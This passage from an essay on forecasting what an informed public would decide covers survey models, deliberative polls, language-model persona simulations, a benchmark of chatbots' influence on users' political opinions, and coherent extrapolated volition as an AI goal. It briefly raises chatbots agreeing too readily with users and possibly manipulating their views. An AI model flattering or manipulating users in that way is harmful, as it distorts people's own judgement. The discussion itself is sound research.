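Remain wins in all five models, which is some evidence that better-informed voters would have been more favourable to it. But the five estimates are weaker evidence than five separate surveys would be, because they all use the same respondents and the same six questions. If those questions are a poor test of what mattered in the referendum, all five estimates are wrong.

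The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The highest estimate is almost 7 points above the lowest, entirely because of the researchers' choices. The lowest is also too close to 50% to be sure that Remain would win. Even a plain percentage from 1,467 people has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, and an estimate that depends heavily on the well-informed minority is less precise.

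The earlier and later effects also use different baselines. The earlier 5.1-point effect is measured from the 49.4% of the sample who supported Remain, and the later effects from Remain's official result of 48.1%. Measured from the official result, the earlier effect would be 6.4 points. The extra 1.3 points come from the difference between the sample and the country, not from knowledge.

### What a quiz measures

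A person can know the health minister's name without knowing anything about how research money is spent. The method therefore works only if quiz scores indicate knowledge relevant to the vote.

Ahlstrom-Vij argues that a few factual questions can measure how much people know about politics, because people who know one part of politics tend to know the others. Somebody who can name several foreign leaders has probably learned the names by following the news, and learned much else that way. He cites Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter, who found that scores on as few as five questions matched interviewers' impressions of how well informed people were. The simulated changes are also larger for groups that we would expect to know less about politics, such as people who left school early, which supports the method.

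But people with good general political knowledge may still not know the particular fact that would change their minds. Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, found that many Americans would hold different political views if they knew specific facts, such as whether crime was rising or how much of the budget went on foreign aid. Measures of general knowledge did not adequately capture this effect. Part of his evidence came from randomised experiments, which test the effect of information better than comparisons between people who happen to know different amounts.

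Barabas, Jerit and colleagues (2014) sort knowledge questions by whether the fact concerns politics in general or a particular policy, and by whether it is long established or recent news. The length of a president's term is general and long established, whereas last month's change to a welfare programme is specific and recent. A voter could answer every question of the first kind and none of the second. In the town's vote on pumping groundwater, the fact that mattered was in a hydrologist's report that nobody had read. Even people with perfect scores on a civics quiz would have voted without knowing it, so raising everybody else to their level would not have helped.

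Another worry is that quizzes test the knowledge educated people have and leave out what it is like to go hungry or suffer racism. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that the model keeps each person's income and race fixed, so it estimates what that person would want if they had quiz knowledge as well as their own experience. This works if well-informed poor people have had much the same experiences as other poor people, but the survey can't show whether they have.

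### Is it the knowledge or the person?

Suppose all ten informed people in group 2 are retired teachers, and 40% of them would have voted yes however little they knew. Learning the quiz answers would then change nobody's vote in group 2, so its other 30 members would stay at 20%. True informed support in the whole electorate would be 36 + 4 + 6, or 46%, and the proposal would lose, although the simulation predicts that it wins with 52%.

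A researcher could correct this mistake if she had recorded people's occupations, but she can't correct for something nobody measured. People learn about politics partly because they are curious, enjoy arguments, or think politicians might listen to them, and any of these traits could affect how they vote. Controlling for education removes some of these differences, but two people with the same degree can differ in all of them.

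This makes some of the results hard to interpret. *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ* quotes the political scientist Robert Erikson, who noticed that full information moves opinion on redistribution to the right in Althaus's simulations, and moves the poor most. Perhaps poor people would want less redistribution if they knew more. But poor people tend to know less about politics, so the few with high scores may be as unusual as the retired teachers.

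Holding authoritarianism fixed cut the information effect on support for Remain from 5.1 points to 2.5. The smaller figure is the better estimate if authoritarian people are less likely to learn about politics and more likely to vote Leave for unrelated reasons. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks the causation also runs the other way, because learning about politics when young can prevent an authoritarian disposition from developing. If so, holding authoritarianism fixed removes part of the effect he wants to measure. A survey taken at one time can't show which explanation is right.

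A similar argument applies to party loyalty. If a woman supports a party because she is mistaken about its policies, learning the truth may lead her to change her party and then her vote. A model that holds her party fixed misses this effect. But loyalty can also lead people to learn more, since keen party members have a reason to follow the news. In that case, leaving party out of the model makes the effect of loyalty look like an effect of knowledge. In the Brexit models, this choice made little difference. Leaving out party changed the later estimate by 0.9 points, and leaving out party and union membership changed the earlier one by 1.2.

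Choosing what a model holds fixed also means deciding what makes someone the same person. Ahlstrom-Vij points out that a model that held nothing fixed would give everyone the same average change, so it would be little help in predicting what a particular person would want. A model that held all of a person's attitudes fixed would show no information effect. He holds demographic facts and a few broad loyalties fixed, which is a reasonable compromise, though a devout voter might think it leaves out what matters most about her.

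Even a perfect version of this method would estimate only informed preferences. It simulates each person knowing more, but separately, so nobody hears from, for example, a worker whose plant will close. It also keeps the parties and their policies as they were, although politicians would probably have campaigned differently if voters had known more.

### A comparison with deliberative polling

If the statistical method mostly picks up hidden traits, its results have no particular reason to match those of a deliberative poll, which follows the same people as they learn. Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, tested this by using both methods on the same sample.

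The two methods gave broadly similar estimates. Political awareness strongly affected individuals' views across a range of prominent policy areas with both methods. Most of these effects cancelled out, so collective opinion usually changed only modestly, but it changed substantially on a significant minority of issues.

This comparison is the best evidence for the statistical method, because the two approaches tend to go wrong for different reasons. A person's background, such as being a retired teacher, can't explain why she changes her mind between Friday and Sunday, and a slanted booklet can't explain differences between people who haven't read it yet. The two methods will easily agree when both predict little change, so the comparison is most informative on the minority of issues where opinion moved a lot. The methods could also share a mistake. If well-educated people in some country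 were wrong about the effects of a tax, the experts at the weekend and the best-informed survey respondents might be wrong about it too.

### Language models as citizens

Unlike a regression, a language model can take part in a discussion. A researcher can give it a persona, such as a 58-year-old farmer with a secondary education, and ask it to answer a survey as that person would. She can then brief several personas, have them argue, and survey them again. If this worked, a ministry could run a deliberative poll cheaply in an afternoon.

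Lisa Argyle and colleagues reported in 2023 that an early language model, given demographic profiles, could reproduce some overall survey results. This gave some reason to expect that a model could predict the informed vote, but predicting how opinions would change is harder than matching current ones.

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) first tested how closely language models could reproduce current public opinion. They had six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, answer eight policy questions from national surveys as 640 Korean personas. The personas' answers differed from the public's by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. For example, 56% of Koreans preferred tax benefits to cash as support for marriage and childbirth, while 11% of the GPT-6-sol personas did.

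The personas were also too alike. Two real people who matched on sex, age, education and region picked the same pair of options from the original environmental questionnaire 4% to 8% of the time, while two matching GPT-6-sol personas did so 46% to 47% of the time. The personas did not reproduce the differences between groups either. In 110 comparisons where one group of Koreans favoured a policy more than another group did, GPT-6-sol got the direction right 49 times and wrong 51 times, with 10 ties.

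### Did the agents listen to each other?

Jang and colleagues then put the personas into groups of six, three on each side of a question. Each agent spoke once in each of three rounds, and the researchers surveyed it privately before the discussion and after every round. Between 35% and 50% of the GPT-6-sol agents changed sides. They replied to one another's points, and most gave reasons for both positions.

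To find out whether the discussion had caused these changes, the researchers ran the same agents again in a "sealed monologue", where each agent still spoke three times but could see only its own speeches. In five of the six models, the groups ended up with nearly the same views as they had after discussion. On whether to put the environment before economic growth, an average of 5.7 of the six GPT-6-sol agents favoured the environment after discussion, and the same number did after monologues. Asking the survey questions again without any speeches changed some answers but left the groups close to an even split.

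The monologues show that the other agents' arguments had little effect on the result. This isn't evidence that the agents' reasoning was flawed, because people can also change their minds by thinking on their own. The larger differences were mostly on whether to protect the environment through penalties or voluntary efforts, the one question that had divided the GPT-6-sol personas to begin with.

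One line added to the first prompt, telling each GPT-6-sol agent which side it supported, had a much bigger effect than the discussion did. It cut the share of agents changing sides from about half to 1% or less. Groups in which no agent changed its mind still scored at least as well as the others for justification, respect and replying to earlier points. A ministry therefore couldn't tell from a thoughtful-looking transcript whether the agents had influenced one another.

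### The Shin-Kori poll

In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Of the participants who chose a side, 57.0% wanted to resume construction when surveyed before they received any information, 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day discussion. The panel recommended resuming construction.

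Those percentages understate the change because they leave out undecided people, who fell from 35.8% of the panel to 3.3%. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. Deliberation seems mainly to have helped people make up their minds, and the undecided split in much the same way as everyone else.

Jang and colleagues tried to reproduce this. For each model, they built 498 agents from real survey respondents' records of age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read a short summary of each side's case and then discussed it in groups of six.

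| Share of those choosing a side who would resume | At the start | After reading | After discussion | After monologues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | n/a |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
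| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

After the discussion, all six models produced a majority for halting construction, so a government relying on any of them would have got the wrong answer. GPT-6-luna and Qwen-3.8-flash came within about 4 points of the panel after reading, but that match could be misleading, because their support for the reactors had fallen while the real panel's had risen.

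When the researchers asked directly, every model correctly named the panel's recommendation, which a forecaster would not have known. In a repeat of the test with a fictional plant name, no model came more than 2 points closer to the real panel and three moved further away, so this knowledge doesn't explain why the models missed the result. GPT-6-luna's final support for resuming construction fell from 45.0% to 18.7% in the repeat, so recognising the real case may have made some simulations look better than they would on a new question.

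Agents also gave too much weight to who made an argument. The researchers showed them a statement against their current position and varied only its attribution. With no attribution, 74.5% of GPT-6-sol agents switched sides. When the statement was attributed to an expert, 33.5% switched, compared with 18.1% when it was attributed to another participant and 92.6% when it was attributed to the agent itself. Participants in an ideal deliberation are supposed to change their minds because an argument is good, but these agents responded largely to its apparent source.

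The simulation was much more limited than the real event, where participants had three days, experts to question and moderators to help. The researchers also turned off the models' extended reasoning and gave each agent only five facts about the person it stood for. A fuller simulation might do better. But five of the six models already differed significantly from the panel before any discussion, so a longer discussion would not have fixed everything.

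### Reversal, overshoot and rigidity

A model could misjudge people's initial opinions and still correctly predict how much those opinions would change. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, tested this with America in One Room, the 2019 poll in Texas. They gave five older models personas with 13 characteristics of the real participants, then surveyed the models with and without the poll's briefing material.

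Five of the questions were about how far participants agreed with statements about their political opponents, such as that "those people" were not thinking clearly. The real participants became slightly less hostile, by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and none of the models matched this change.

- GPT-5.1 had a reversal. Its personas became 0.50 points more hostile, and this happened among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike.
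- Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B overshot. Their personas became less hostile, but by 1.04 to 1.42 points, which is five to seven times the human change.
- DeepSeek V3 was rigid, with a change of only 0.02.

GPT-5.1 moved in the wrong direction on 12 of 47 policy questions, but on four of the five questions about opponents. Wali and Tayyab think its personas conformed to a stereotype of angry partisans instead of responding to the briefing. They accept that the models' answers alone can't prove this.

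They also replaced the briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. The GPT-5.1 and Gemini personas both became 0.75 points less hostile to their political opponents. Wali and Tayyab conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's reversal, which seems right. But the result is also a reason to distrust the figures for overshoot, because a good part of the 1.36 points that Gemini's personas moved after the political briefing may have nothing to do with politics.

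Letting agents see one another's answers cut GPT-5.1's reversals on the five questions from four to one, but it increased Gemini's overshoot from 6.5 to 18 times the human change. A researcher would therefore need a real deliberative poll to learn how a particular model fails before choosing a remedy. Wali and Tayyab recommend running a small one before trusting any simulation. They also note that the real participants spent the weekend in discussion while the personas mostly read, which may explain some of the difference.

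### Where simulation shows more promise

The Shin-Kori agents were good only at identifying which of two groups was more favourable. When two groups of real respondents differed by more than 5 points before the poll, the agents were right in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons, depending on the model. That is much better than the personas' record on the eight policy questions, perhaps because the Shin-Kori agents were given the party each person supported. Such comparisons could help a campaigner find which groups are likely to oppose a policy, even if the percentages are wrong.

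Agents could also represent particular people instead of types of people. Wali and Tayyab cite a 2025 paper by Daniel Jarrett and colleagues on language agents as "digital representatives" in collective decisions. An agent given a woman's statements on dozens of earlier issues would have far more information than one given only her age and province. She could also say whether it had voted as she would have. That would be a good test of whether it predicted her present opinions correctly, but testing its prediction of her informed opinion would still require somebody to inform her.

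The Shin-Kori experiment suggests why knowing present opinions might not be enough to predict an informed vote. When Jang and colleagues told the agents how their real respondents had first answered, the final results came closer to the panel's, but mostly because the agents stuck to the answers they were given. Between 88% and 100% of agents whose own view differed from that answer ended up adopting it. Repeating first answers works fairly well when a panel's balance of opinion hardly changes, but would fail if deliberation shifted it.

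Jang and colleagues see more promise in using simulated discussions to find arguments. Their GPT-6-sol agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first speech and 4.1 by the end. The organisers of the town's poll on the flood barrier could run such a discussion before printing their booklet, and might find they had left out the option of moving the tenants to higher ground. This could help even if the agents didn't resemble the town's residents, since real people would still judge the option. Nobody has shown that the arguments cover the range of views a real public would raise, and the surveys that Jang and colleagues used can't test this.

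### Using polls to judge a model's influence

Millions of people now discuss politics with chatbots, and this may change their views. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls to judge whether this influence is good. People discuss proposals with a model, which isn't asked to imitate anybody, and the paper compares how their opinions change with how opinions changed in deliberative polls on the same proposals.

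Deliberative polls could serve as a benchmark for how a language model changes its users' opinions, because people who disagree about nuclear power may still agree that such a poll is a fair way to change somebody's mind about it. If poll participants came to favour nuclear power more and a universal cash grant less, a model does well when its users' opinions shift in the same directions. Shifts in the opposite directions are a reason to look for bias or manipulation.

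The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and used 65 proposals from four earlier polls. Three-quarters of the participants discussed a political topic with one of six models, for about ten minutes on average, while the rest chatted about travel. Where opinion on a proposal had moved most in the polls, it tended to move in the same direction after the political conversations. There was no sign of this among those who chatted about travel, so merely using a chatbot doesn't explain it. The six models had very similar effects.

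This result is more encouraging than those from the simulations, perhaps because real people were doing the thinking. It suggests that a conversation with a chatbot might be a cheap, rough substitute for part of a deliberative poll, but it did not replace meeting opponents. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale in the original polls, but did not narrow after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may agree too readily with their users, though they haven't tested this.

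They also warn developers against training models to score well on the benchmark. A deliberative poll can be out of date or have a poor booklet, and a chatbot might give people better information than the poll did. Suppose the booklet on the flood barrier left out the plan to move the tenants, and the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot's users might turn against the barrier while the poll's participants had come to support it, and this would lower the chatbot's score.

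## Would a correct prediction of the informed vote have authority over the public?

Suppose one hundred residents of the riverside town vote 55 to 45 against the flood barrier. The mayor then receives a forecast, which everyone knows to be accurate, that they would have voted 60 to 40 in favour if they had been well informed and had discussed it on fair terms. If the authority claim is true, she ought to build the barrier, even if she thinks that moving the tenants to higher ground would be better.

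### Deciding for a patient who cannot decide

Doctors already follow a rule of this kind, called substituted judgement. When a patient is unconscious or too confused to choose, whoever decides for him should try to choose what he would have chosen in the present circumstances if competent. Keren gives the example of a Jehovah's Witness who needs a blood transfusion. If his doctors are certain that he would have refused it, they should withhold it, even if they are quite certain that it would be best for him. They should go by his best interests only when they lack decisive evidence of what he would have decided.

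The rule applies when an informed decision by the patient would have settled the matter, he can't make one now, and somebody else can know what it would have been. On a question such as where to store nuclear waste, a modern public may seem to meet all three conditions. An informed democratic vote would settle the matter, but the public can't hold one, because most people don't know the science, have little reason to study it and are easy to mislead. And we are assuming that somebody knows how the vote would have gone.

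Fishkin himself makes the comparison with medical consent. He describes the choice as one between "debilitated but actual opinion" and "deliberative and counterfactual opinion", and prefers the second. Deliberative polls have already guided some decisions, such as the choice of party candidates in Greece and of infrastructure projects in Wenling, China.

The alternatives make the comparison more attractive. If the mayor follows the actual vote, she may act on a mistake that many of the voters would disown. If she follows her own judgement, she puts her values in place of theirs. Following the forecast seems to avoid both problems. The argument for doing so is:

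1. If a patient cannot decide, and others know what he would have decided if informed, they should do that, even if it is not best for him.
2. An uninformed public is like that patient in every way that matters here.
3. So if officials know what the public would have decided if informed, they should do that, even if it is not best for the public.

Keren accepts the first premise and gives three reasons for rejecting the second.

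### One patient and many citizens

When doctors withhold the transfusion, they sacrifice the patient's interests to his own values, whereas a collective verdict can sacrifice some people's interests to other people's values. Suppose the forecast had instead been that 60 informed homeowners would outvote 40 tenants and spend the $30 million on a concert hall. An official who obeyed it would sacrifice the tenants' safety to the homeowners' love of music. Your right to run your own life requires me to respect your decisions about that life, but not about somebody else's. Keren, borrowing a phrase from Rawls, says that the medical comparison ignores "the distinction between persons".

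His second reason is that a majority's vote may not reflect the majority's principles. This happens in the discursive dilemma, where most members of a group accept each premise of an argument but most reject its conclusion. A doctor who follows a patient's decision also follows the values behind it, whereas an official who follows a group's vote may be acting against principles that most of the group holds. This objection is narrower than the first, since people's votes and principles agree on many questions.

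Both objections seem to apply to real votes too. A real referendum can also sacrifice the tenants, and a real majority can be as inconsistent as a predicted one, yet few people conclude that real votes have no authority. Keren replies that a community may well have a right to govern itself, even when this harms some of its members, but that it exercises this right through the decisions it actually makes. His case therefore depends mostly on his third reason, that only actual decisions create commitments.

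### Why hypothetical consent does not bind

Suppose you would have sold your bicycle to your neighbour for $150 last week, but he didn't offer. He can't now take it from your shed and leave $150 on the floor. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this point in 1975 about the agreement in Rawls's original position, writing that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Signing a contract can give you a new reason to act, but the fact that you would have signed one can only reveal reasons you already had, such as that $150 was a good price.

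Keren applies this to votes. When a town votes against a barrier, it takes a position. Its residents know what they decided, and can notice if it conflicts with what they decided last year. If we said, on the basis of the forecast, that the town "really" wanted the barrier, we would be attributing a very odd sort of belief to it, one that the residents could discover only through a complicated social-science experiment and that would have no tendency to affect what they said or did.

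The doctors who withhold blood from the Jehovah's Witness are respecting a faith he actually holds, even though he never refused this transfusion. They infer from that faith what he would have said, so his case is not a counterexample. The opinions recorded in a deliberative poll, by contrast, may not express anything the public was already committed to, because the organisers record them after putting people through an unusual experience.

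This reply works better against forecasts of a whole deliberation than against forecasts that only correct people's factual mistakes, which are closer to substituted judgement. The voter who mixed up policies A and B already cared about the environment, and her preference for B follows from that about as directly as the Witness's refusal follows from his faith, whereas the voter who changed her mind after hearing from the worker at the plant had come to care about something new. But Keren's first objection still applies to forecasts that only correct mistakes, because the voter's choice between A and B affects everybody else.

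In his earlier paper, Keren argues that the usual arguments for democracy don't support the authority claim without an appeal to medicine. John Stuart Mill valued democracy partly because taking part in it improves citizens' characters, but citizens don't take part when an official reads a forecast. They also don't govern themselves when somebody calculates what they would have done. An argument from equality looks more promising, because an imagined vote can count everyone equally. But Keren thinks a plausible principle of equality would also give people equal rights that no majority could override, such as a right to their own property. Such a right would protect a resident's garden from the ideal verdict, but it is less clearly a reason to stop the verdict from deciding how public money is spent.

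Keren also finds an implication of the authority claim unacceptable. If policy only has to match what an informed public would choose, it doesn't matter how misinformed the actual public is, as long as officials can forecast that choice well. By that standard, schools could teach creationism as science and companies could deceive voters about their products, and democracy would be working just as well. Keren thinks systematic deception of the public is one of the most serious threats to a democracy, and that the only remedy may be to fight the ignorance itself.

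### Telling ignorance from a difference of interests

Keren still thinks officials should want to know the informed vote, because it can help explain why the public and scientists disagree. Scientists know more than the public, but they also have different interests, so neither side can easily tell which difference is causing a dispute.

Suppose 85% of geologists support an underground store for nuclear waste and 70% of the people who live nearby oppose it. The geologists think the residents don't understand the risks, while the residents think the geologists don't mind the risks because they live somewhere else. Informed residents would know more of what the geologists know but keep their own interests. If 65% of them would support the store, the residents have some reason to suspect that they oppose it out of ignorance. If 68% would still oppose it, the geologists have reason to look for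 another explanation, such as a fall in house prices or a company with a history of hiding leaks.

Neither a survey of the actual residents nor a statement from the geologists could tell these explanations apart. Using the forecast this way also gives both groups a next step without requiring them to treat it as an order. The residents can ask what their informed selves would have learned, or the geologists can ask what they have overlooked.

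### An election decided by a model

Ahlstrom-Vij would let a prediction of the informed vote determine the winner, but only after everybody had taken part. In his "modelled democracy", voters give a long face-to-face interview, which includes a short political quiz, instead of filling in a ballot paper. A statistical model like the one he used for the British referendum then estimates the informed vote from their answers. If experts disagree about what the model should hold fixed, they can run several reasonable models and average the results. He would not use the method for electorates of fewer than about 1,000 people, because the estimates would be too unreliable.

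Ahlstrom-Vij offers this as a proposal worth investigating and does not claim that any country should adopt it yet. His main argument is that a person's informed preferences are her real ones, which he supports by appealing to regret. When the voter who mixed up policies A and B discovers her mistake, her own vote for A will trouble her more than a stranger's would. He thinks this is because she acted against what she really wanted, whereas the stranger merely backed a bad policy.

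Regretting a choice is weak evidence that a person secretly preferred something else at the time, because people can feel a special responsibility for their own past choices. A man may be much more ashamed of having bullied a classmate than of other people's bullying, even though he wanted to bully him at the time.

Even if the argument from regret succeeds, the model still needs a right to rule. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund holds that political rule is legitimate only if it is acceptable to all qualified points of view, which roughly means that nobody can reasonably object to it. He uses this requirement against Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Educated people are more likely to be rich and white, and someone could reasonably suspect that they share biases whose harm outweighs the benefit of their education. The philosopher Jason Brennan, who wants to restrict voting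 to competent citizens, concedes that his proposal fails the requirement.

Ahlstrom-Vij considers several objections and argues that none of them shows that modelled democracy fails it too:

- To the objection that his system abolishes voting, he replies that voting is valuable as a means of getting government to follow people's preferences, and that the model does this better.
- To the charge of paternalism, he replies that a vote affects everybody, so it deserves less protection than a choice about one's own life.
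- Some people may refuse to accept results that come out of a model. He cites research suggesting that people obey laws they dislike if they feel that somebody listened to them, and expects a long interview to achieve this better than a ballot paper.
- The model may miss some bias that comes with political knowledge. He replies that researchers can add any characteristic that critics name. If critics say only that some unknown bias might remain, they are demanding a certainty that no electoral system can offer, since low turnout and partisan district boundaries distort ordinary elections too.

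The last reply leaves out one reason people accept ordinary elections. Each adult has one vote, so somebody who thinks the voters chose badly can still see that the procedure treated her as an equal. The case for the model depends much more on accuracy than the case for elections does, so reasonable doubts about accuracy weaken it more. Researchers can reasonably disagree even about known modelling choices, such as whether the Brexit models should have held authoritarianism fixed.

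The model also gives people very unequal influence. In the earlier example of 100 homeowners and tenants, the model put informed support at 52% by assuming that everyone would vote like the informed members of their own group. There were 30 informed homeowners out of 60 and 10 informed tenants out of 40, so switching one person's vote from no to yes has these effects:

| Who switches | Change in an ordinary count | Change in the modelled result |
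|---|---|---|
| An informed homeowner | 1 vote | 2 votes |
| An informed tenant | 1 vote | 4 votes |
| An uninformed homeowner or tenant | 1 vote | None |

All 60 uninformed residents could change sides without affecting the result, while one informed tenant could reverse it by switching from yes to no. The regression models researchers normally use would give uninformed votes some influence, but generally less than informed votes.

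The model is fairer to tenants as a group than Mill's extra votes would be, because tenants keep their full share of the weight. But an uninformed tenant could reasonably complain that other people are speaking for her. Brennan classes a similar scheme as rule by the knowledgeable. Ahlstrom-Vij disagrees because his proposal keeps a universal franchise. The table gives some support to Brennan's view, and a voter who saw the table might not feel that the interviewer had listened to her after all.

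### Lafont's objection to blind deference

In *Democracy without Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) imagines deliberative polls that always predict correctly. Towns run a poll on a local issue and then inform all their residents, whose considered opinion matches the poll every time. Convinced by this record, the citizens of a country vote in a referendum to let polls decide contested questions from then on.

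Dworkin's point about contracts does not apply here, because the citizens have actually consented. But the polls' authority comes from that consent. If the citizens had voted to be bound by a committee of engineers instead, the committee would have had the same authority without predicting what anybody thought.

Lafont argues that this country would no longer govern itself and that most of its citizens would be "dominated by their better selves but dominated nonetheless". The few hundred people in each poll would understand the reasons for the resulting law, and everyone else would have to obey it without that understanding. As poll participants changed their minds on one issue after another, the laws would move further from what most citizens believed, and those citizens would have had no part in the discussions that might have persuaded them.

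Lafont's other objection is that a citizen can't infer her own informed view from even a perfect prediction of the majority's. If participants in a poll hear the same evidence and arguments and then vote 60 to 40 to legalise a drug, a citizen who didn't take part can't assume that she would have joined the majority. When she follows the advice of a party or a charity, she has reason to think that it shares her values. She has no such reason to trust the majority of a random sample, so Lafont calls this deference blind. Predicting each citizen's view separately would answer this objection, but it still wouldn't give citizens any part in making the law.

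The political theorists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren have proposed that citizens trust such a group more readily the closer it comes to consensus. Lafont replies that near-agreement may only reflect the settled opinion of the majority culture. Many views that most people now accept began with a small minority, and they would have spread less easily if inattentive citizens had automatically voted with the majority.

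In the English city of Leicester, a citizens' jury recommended one plan for reorganising the hospitals, and 150,000 people signed a petition demanding another. The jurors had studied the question, but the public had not elected them and could not hold them to account. Lafont sees no clear basis for giving the jurors' judgement more weight than the public's.

Fishkin disagrees with Lafont about what such a gap means. He had written that the informed views of people in a deliberative poll are not widely shared, because the rest of the public is probably still "disengaged and inattentive". Lafont quoted this and replied that it was precisely the problem. In *Cristina Lafont's Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics*, Fishkin answers that it is "precisely the solution". A poll is useful because its participants have done the thinking that most people have no particular reason to do. Officials who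 ignore it may end up following opinions that hardly anybody has thought much about.

Fishkin's reply is a good reason to hold the poll and take it seriously, but it doesn't show that people who were not there must obey its result. He had earlier described a deliberative poll as having "recommending force", which is compatible with leaving the decision to the public. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont defends using deliberative groups to increase public participation rather than giving them power to decide.

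The mayor could follow this advice by publishing the forecast, explaining which arguments would have changed people's minds, and holding the vote again. If the residents consider these arguments, they will vote for the barrier by about 60 to 40. If they don't, the result may again be 55 to 45 against. A serious drawback of Lafont's position is that the tenants would then stay at risk of a flood that the residents would have paid to prevent had they thought about it.

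### Using AI to prompt discussion

In Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, the supercomputer Multivac interviews a single US citizen and works out from the answers who should govern the country. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, discuss why a democracy should not hand its decisions to a machine like this, even a very good one. They think language models could help a public understand itself, as long as nobody treats the output as binding.

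Revel and Pénigaud propose a tool called an "AI Reflector". Each person privately writes what she thinks about an open question, such as what the town should do about flooding. A language model responds with facts, other people's experiences and arguments against her view, and she revises her answer. The model then summarises everybody's answers, including where people agree and which disagreements remain. The summary therefore describes considered opinions that people have expressed, rather than simulating a deliberation by the whole public. Revel and Pénigaud compare it to a compass, which helps people find their way without prescribing a route.

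Revel and Pénigaud give several reasons for not making a language model's summary of public statements binding. Anyone can understand how an election turns votes into a result, but even experts can't fully trace how a model turns thousands of statements into a paragraph. The model can produce a plausible justification for almost any summary, but it can't take responsibility for one as an elected official can. And if people came to believe that the system was wiser than they were, they might defer to it blindly because they thought nobody was qualified to challenge it. Revel and Pénigaud also doubt that there is a single collective will for any system to find.

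Their alternative also has problems, which they acknowledge. A model that prompts people to reflect could push them towards a view, and its summary could be biased or contain made-up claims. One earlier system of this kind, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, was tested on groups of about five people, so it is unclear whether the approach would work for a town. Politicians might also use a summary to justify what they had already decided. But if the summary isn't binding, residents who don't recognise their views in it can say so before anybody acts on it.

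Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, reach a similar conclusion about who should choose research priorities. They imagine an AI that knows people's values perfectly, and compare it to one that predicts an election result with certainty. Announcing the predicted winner would not replace the election, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. They would still welcome AI systems that proposed research agendas, as long as people set the standards for judging the proposals and kept real power to reject them. They accept that human judgement can be slow and biased, and would let communities delegate many routine choices.

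They cite Kitcher for the idea that deliberation among the people affected settles which research matters. But Kitcher's deliberation is hypothetical, and he sees no need for anyone to hold it. If a perfect forecast can't replace an election, knowing the outcome of Kitcher's ideal conversation can't replace a public decision about research either. So the election example supports Keren's view of Kitcher's ideal more than it supports Kitcher.

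The example shows that accuracy alone does not give a forecast authority, but it is less helpful for cases where nobody has time to vote. Suppose the river is rising, and the mayor has an hour to decide whether to open a floodgate that would save the town's houses but destroy its old cemetery. The residents have made no decision for her to override, and they can't make one in time. If she knows what they would choose if informed, she has good reason to follow that choice over her own preference, much as the doctors follow the patient's. She would still need to consider the families whose graves would be washed away, since the majority's willingness to lose the cemetery doesn't mean those families are willing.

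## Can an AI system take its goals from extrapolated human wishes?

A mayor can treat a forecast of the informed vote as advice and leave the decision to residents, but the designers of a very powerful AI system may not have that option. If the system will act on its own, and people may be unable to stop or correct it later, the designers have to choose its goals beforehand. Some AI researchers have proposed aiming it at the verdict people would reach under ideal deliberation.

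Having the system do whatever people ask is risky because people can ask for the wrong thing. Yudkowsky imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Like the voter who mixed up policies A and B, Fred would be disappointed to get what he asked for. He might be able to choose again, but the effects of a mistaken request to a system that can reshape the world could be impossible to undo.

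The designers could instead give the system a fixed list of values. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm argue in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) that human values are difficult to specify. A list could easily leave something out, and Yudkowsky worries about a system that protects people from pain but gives no weight to their liberty. A list would also preserve its authors' mistakes. Arbital's page on his proposal gives the example of ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence to pursue glorious deaths in battle. People today may have blind spots that are just as bad. Letting the system's values drift would not help, because they could drift for the worse.

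Another approach, called indirect normativity, is to describe a process for arriving at values and have the system work out where that process would lead. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of asking what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

### Coherent extrapolated volition, clause by clause

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is based on what humanity would want under several conditions. The first is that people know more. For example, suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. If he knew where it was, he would ask for box B.

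The second condition is that people think faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. Someone might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. If he would find and prefer a simpler method after another week of thought, his extrapolated volition is for that method.

The extrapolated people must also be more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts others. The system examines Fred's mind and finds that his real reason is hatred. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. This condition depends on Fred's wish to be better, so it would not change the imagined Caligula, who is content with his cruelty.

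The system must also extrapolate people as if they had "grown up farther together", not as if each had spent the time alone in a padded cell, because people develop their values partly by living and arguing with others.

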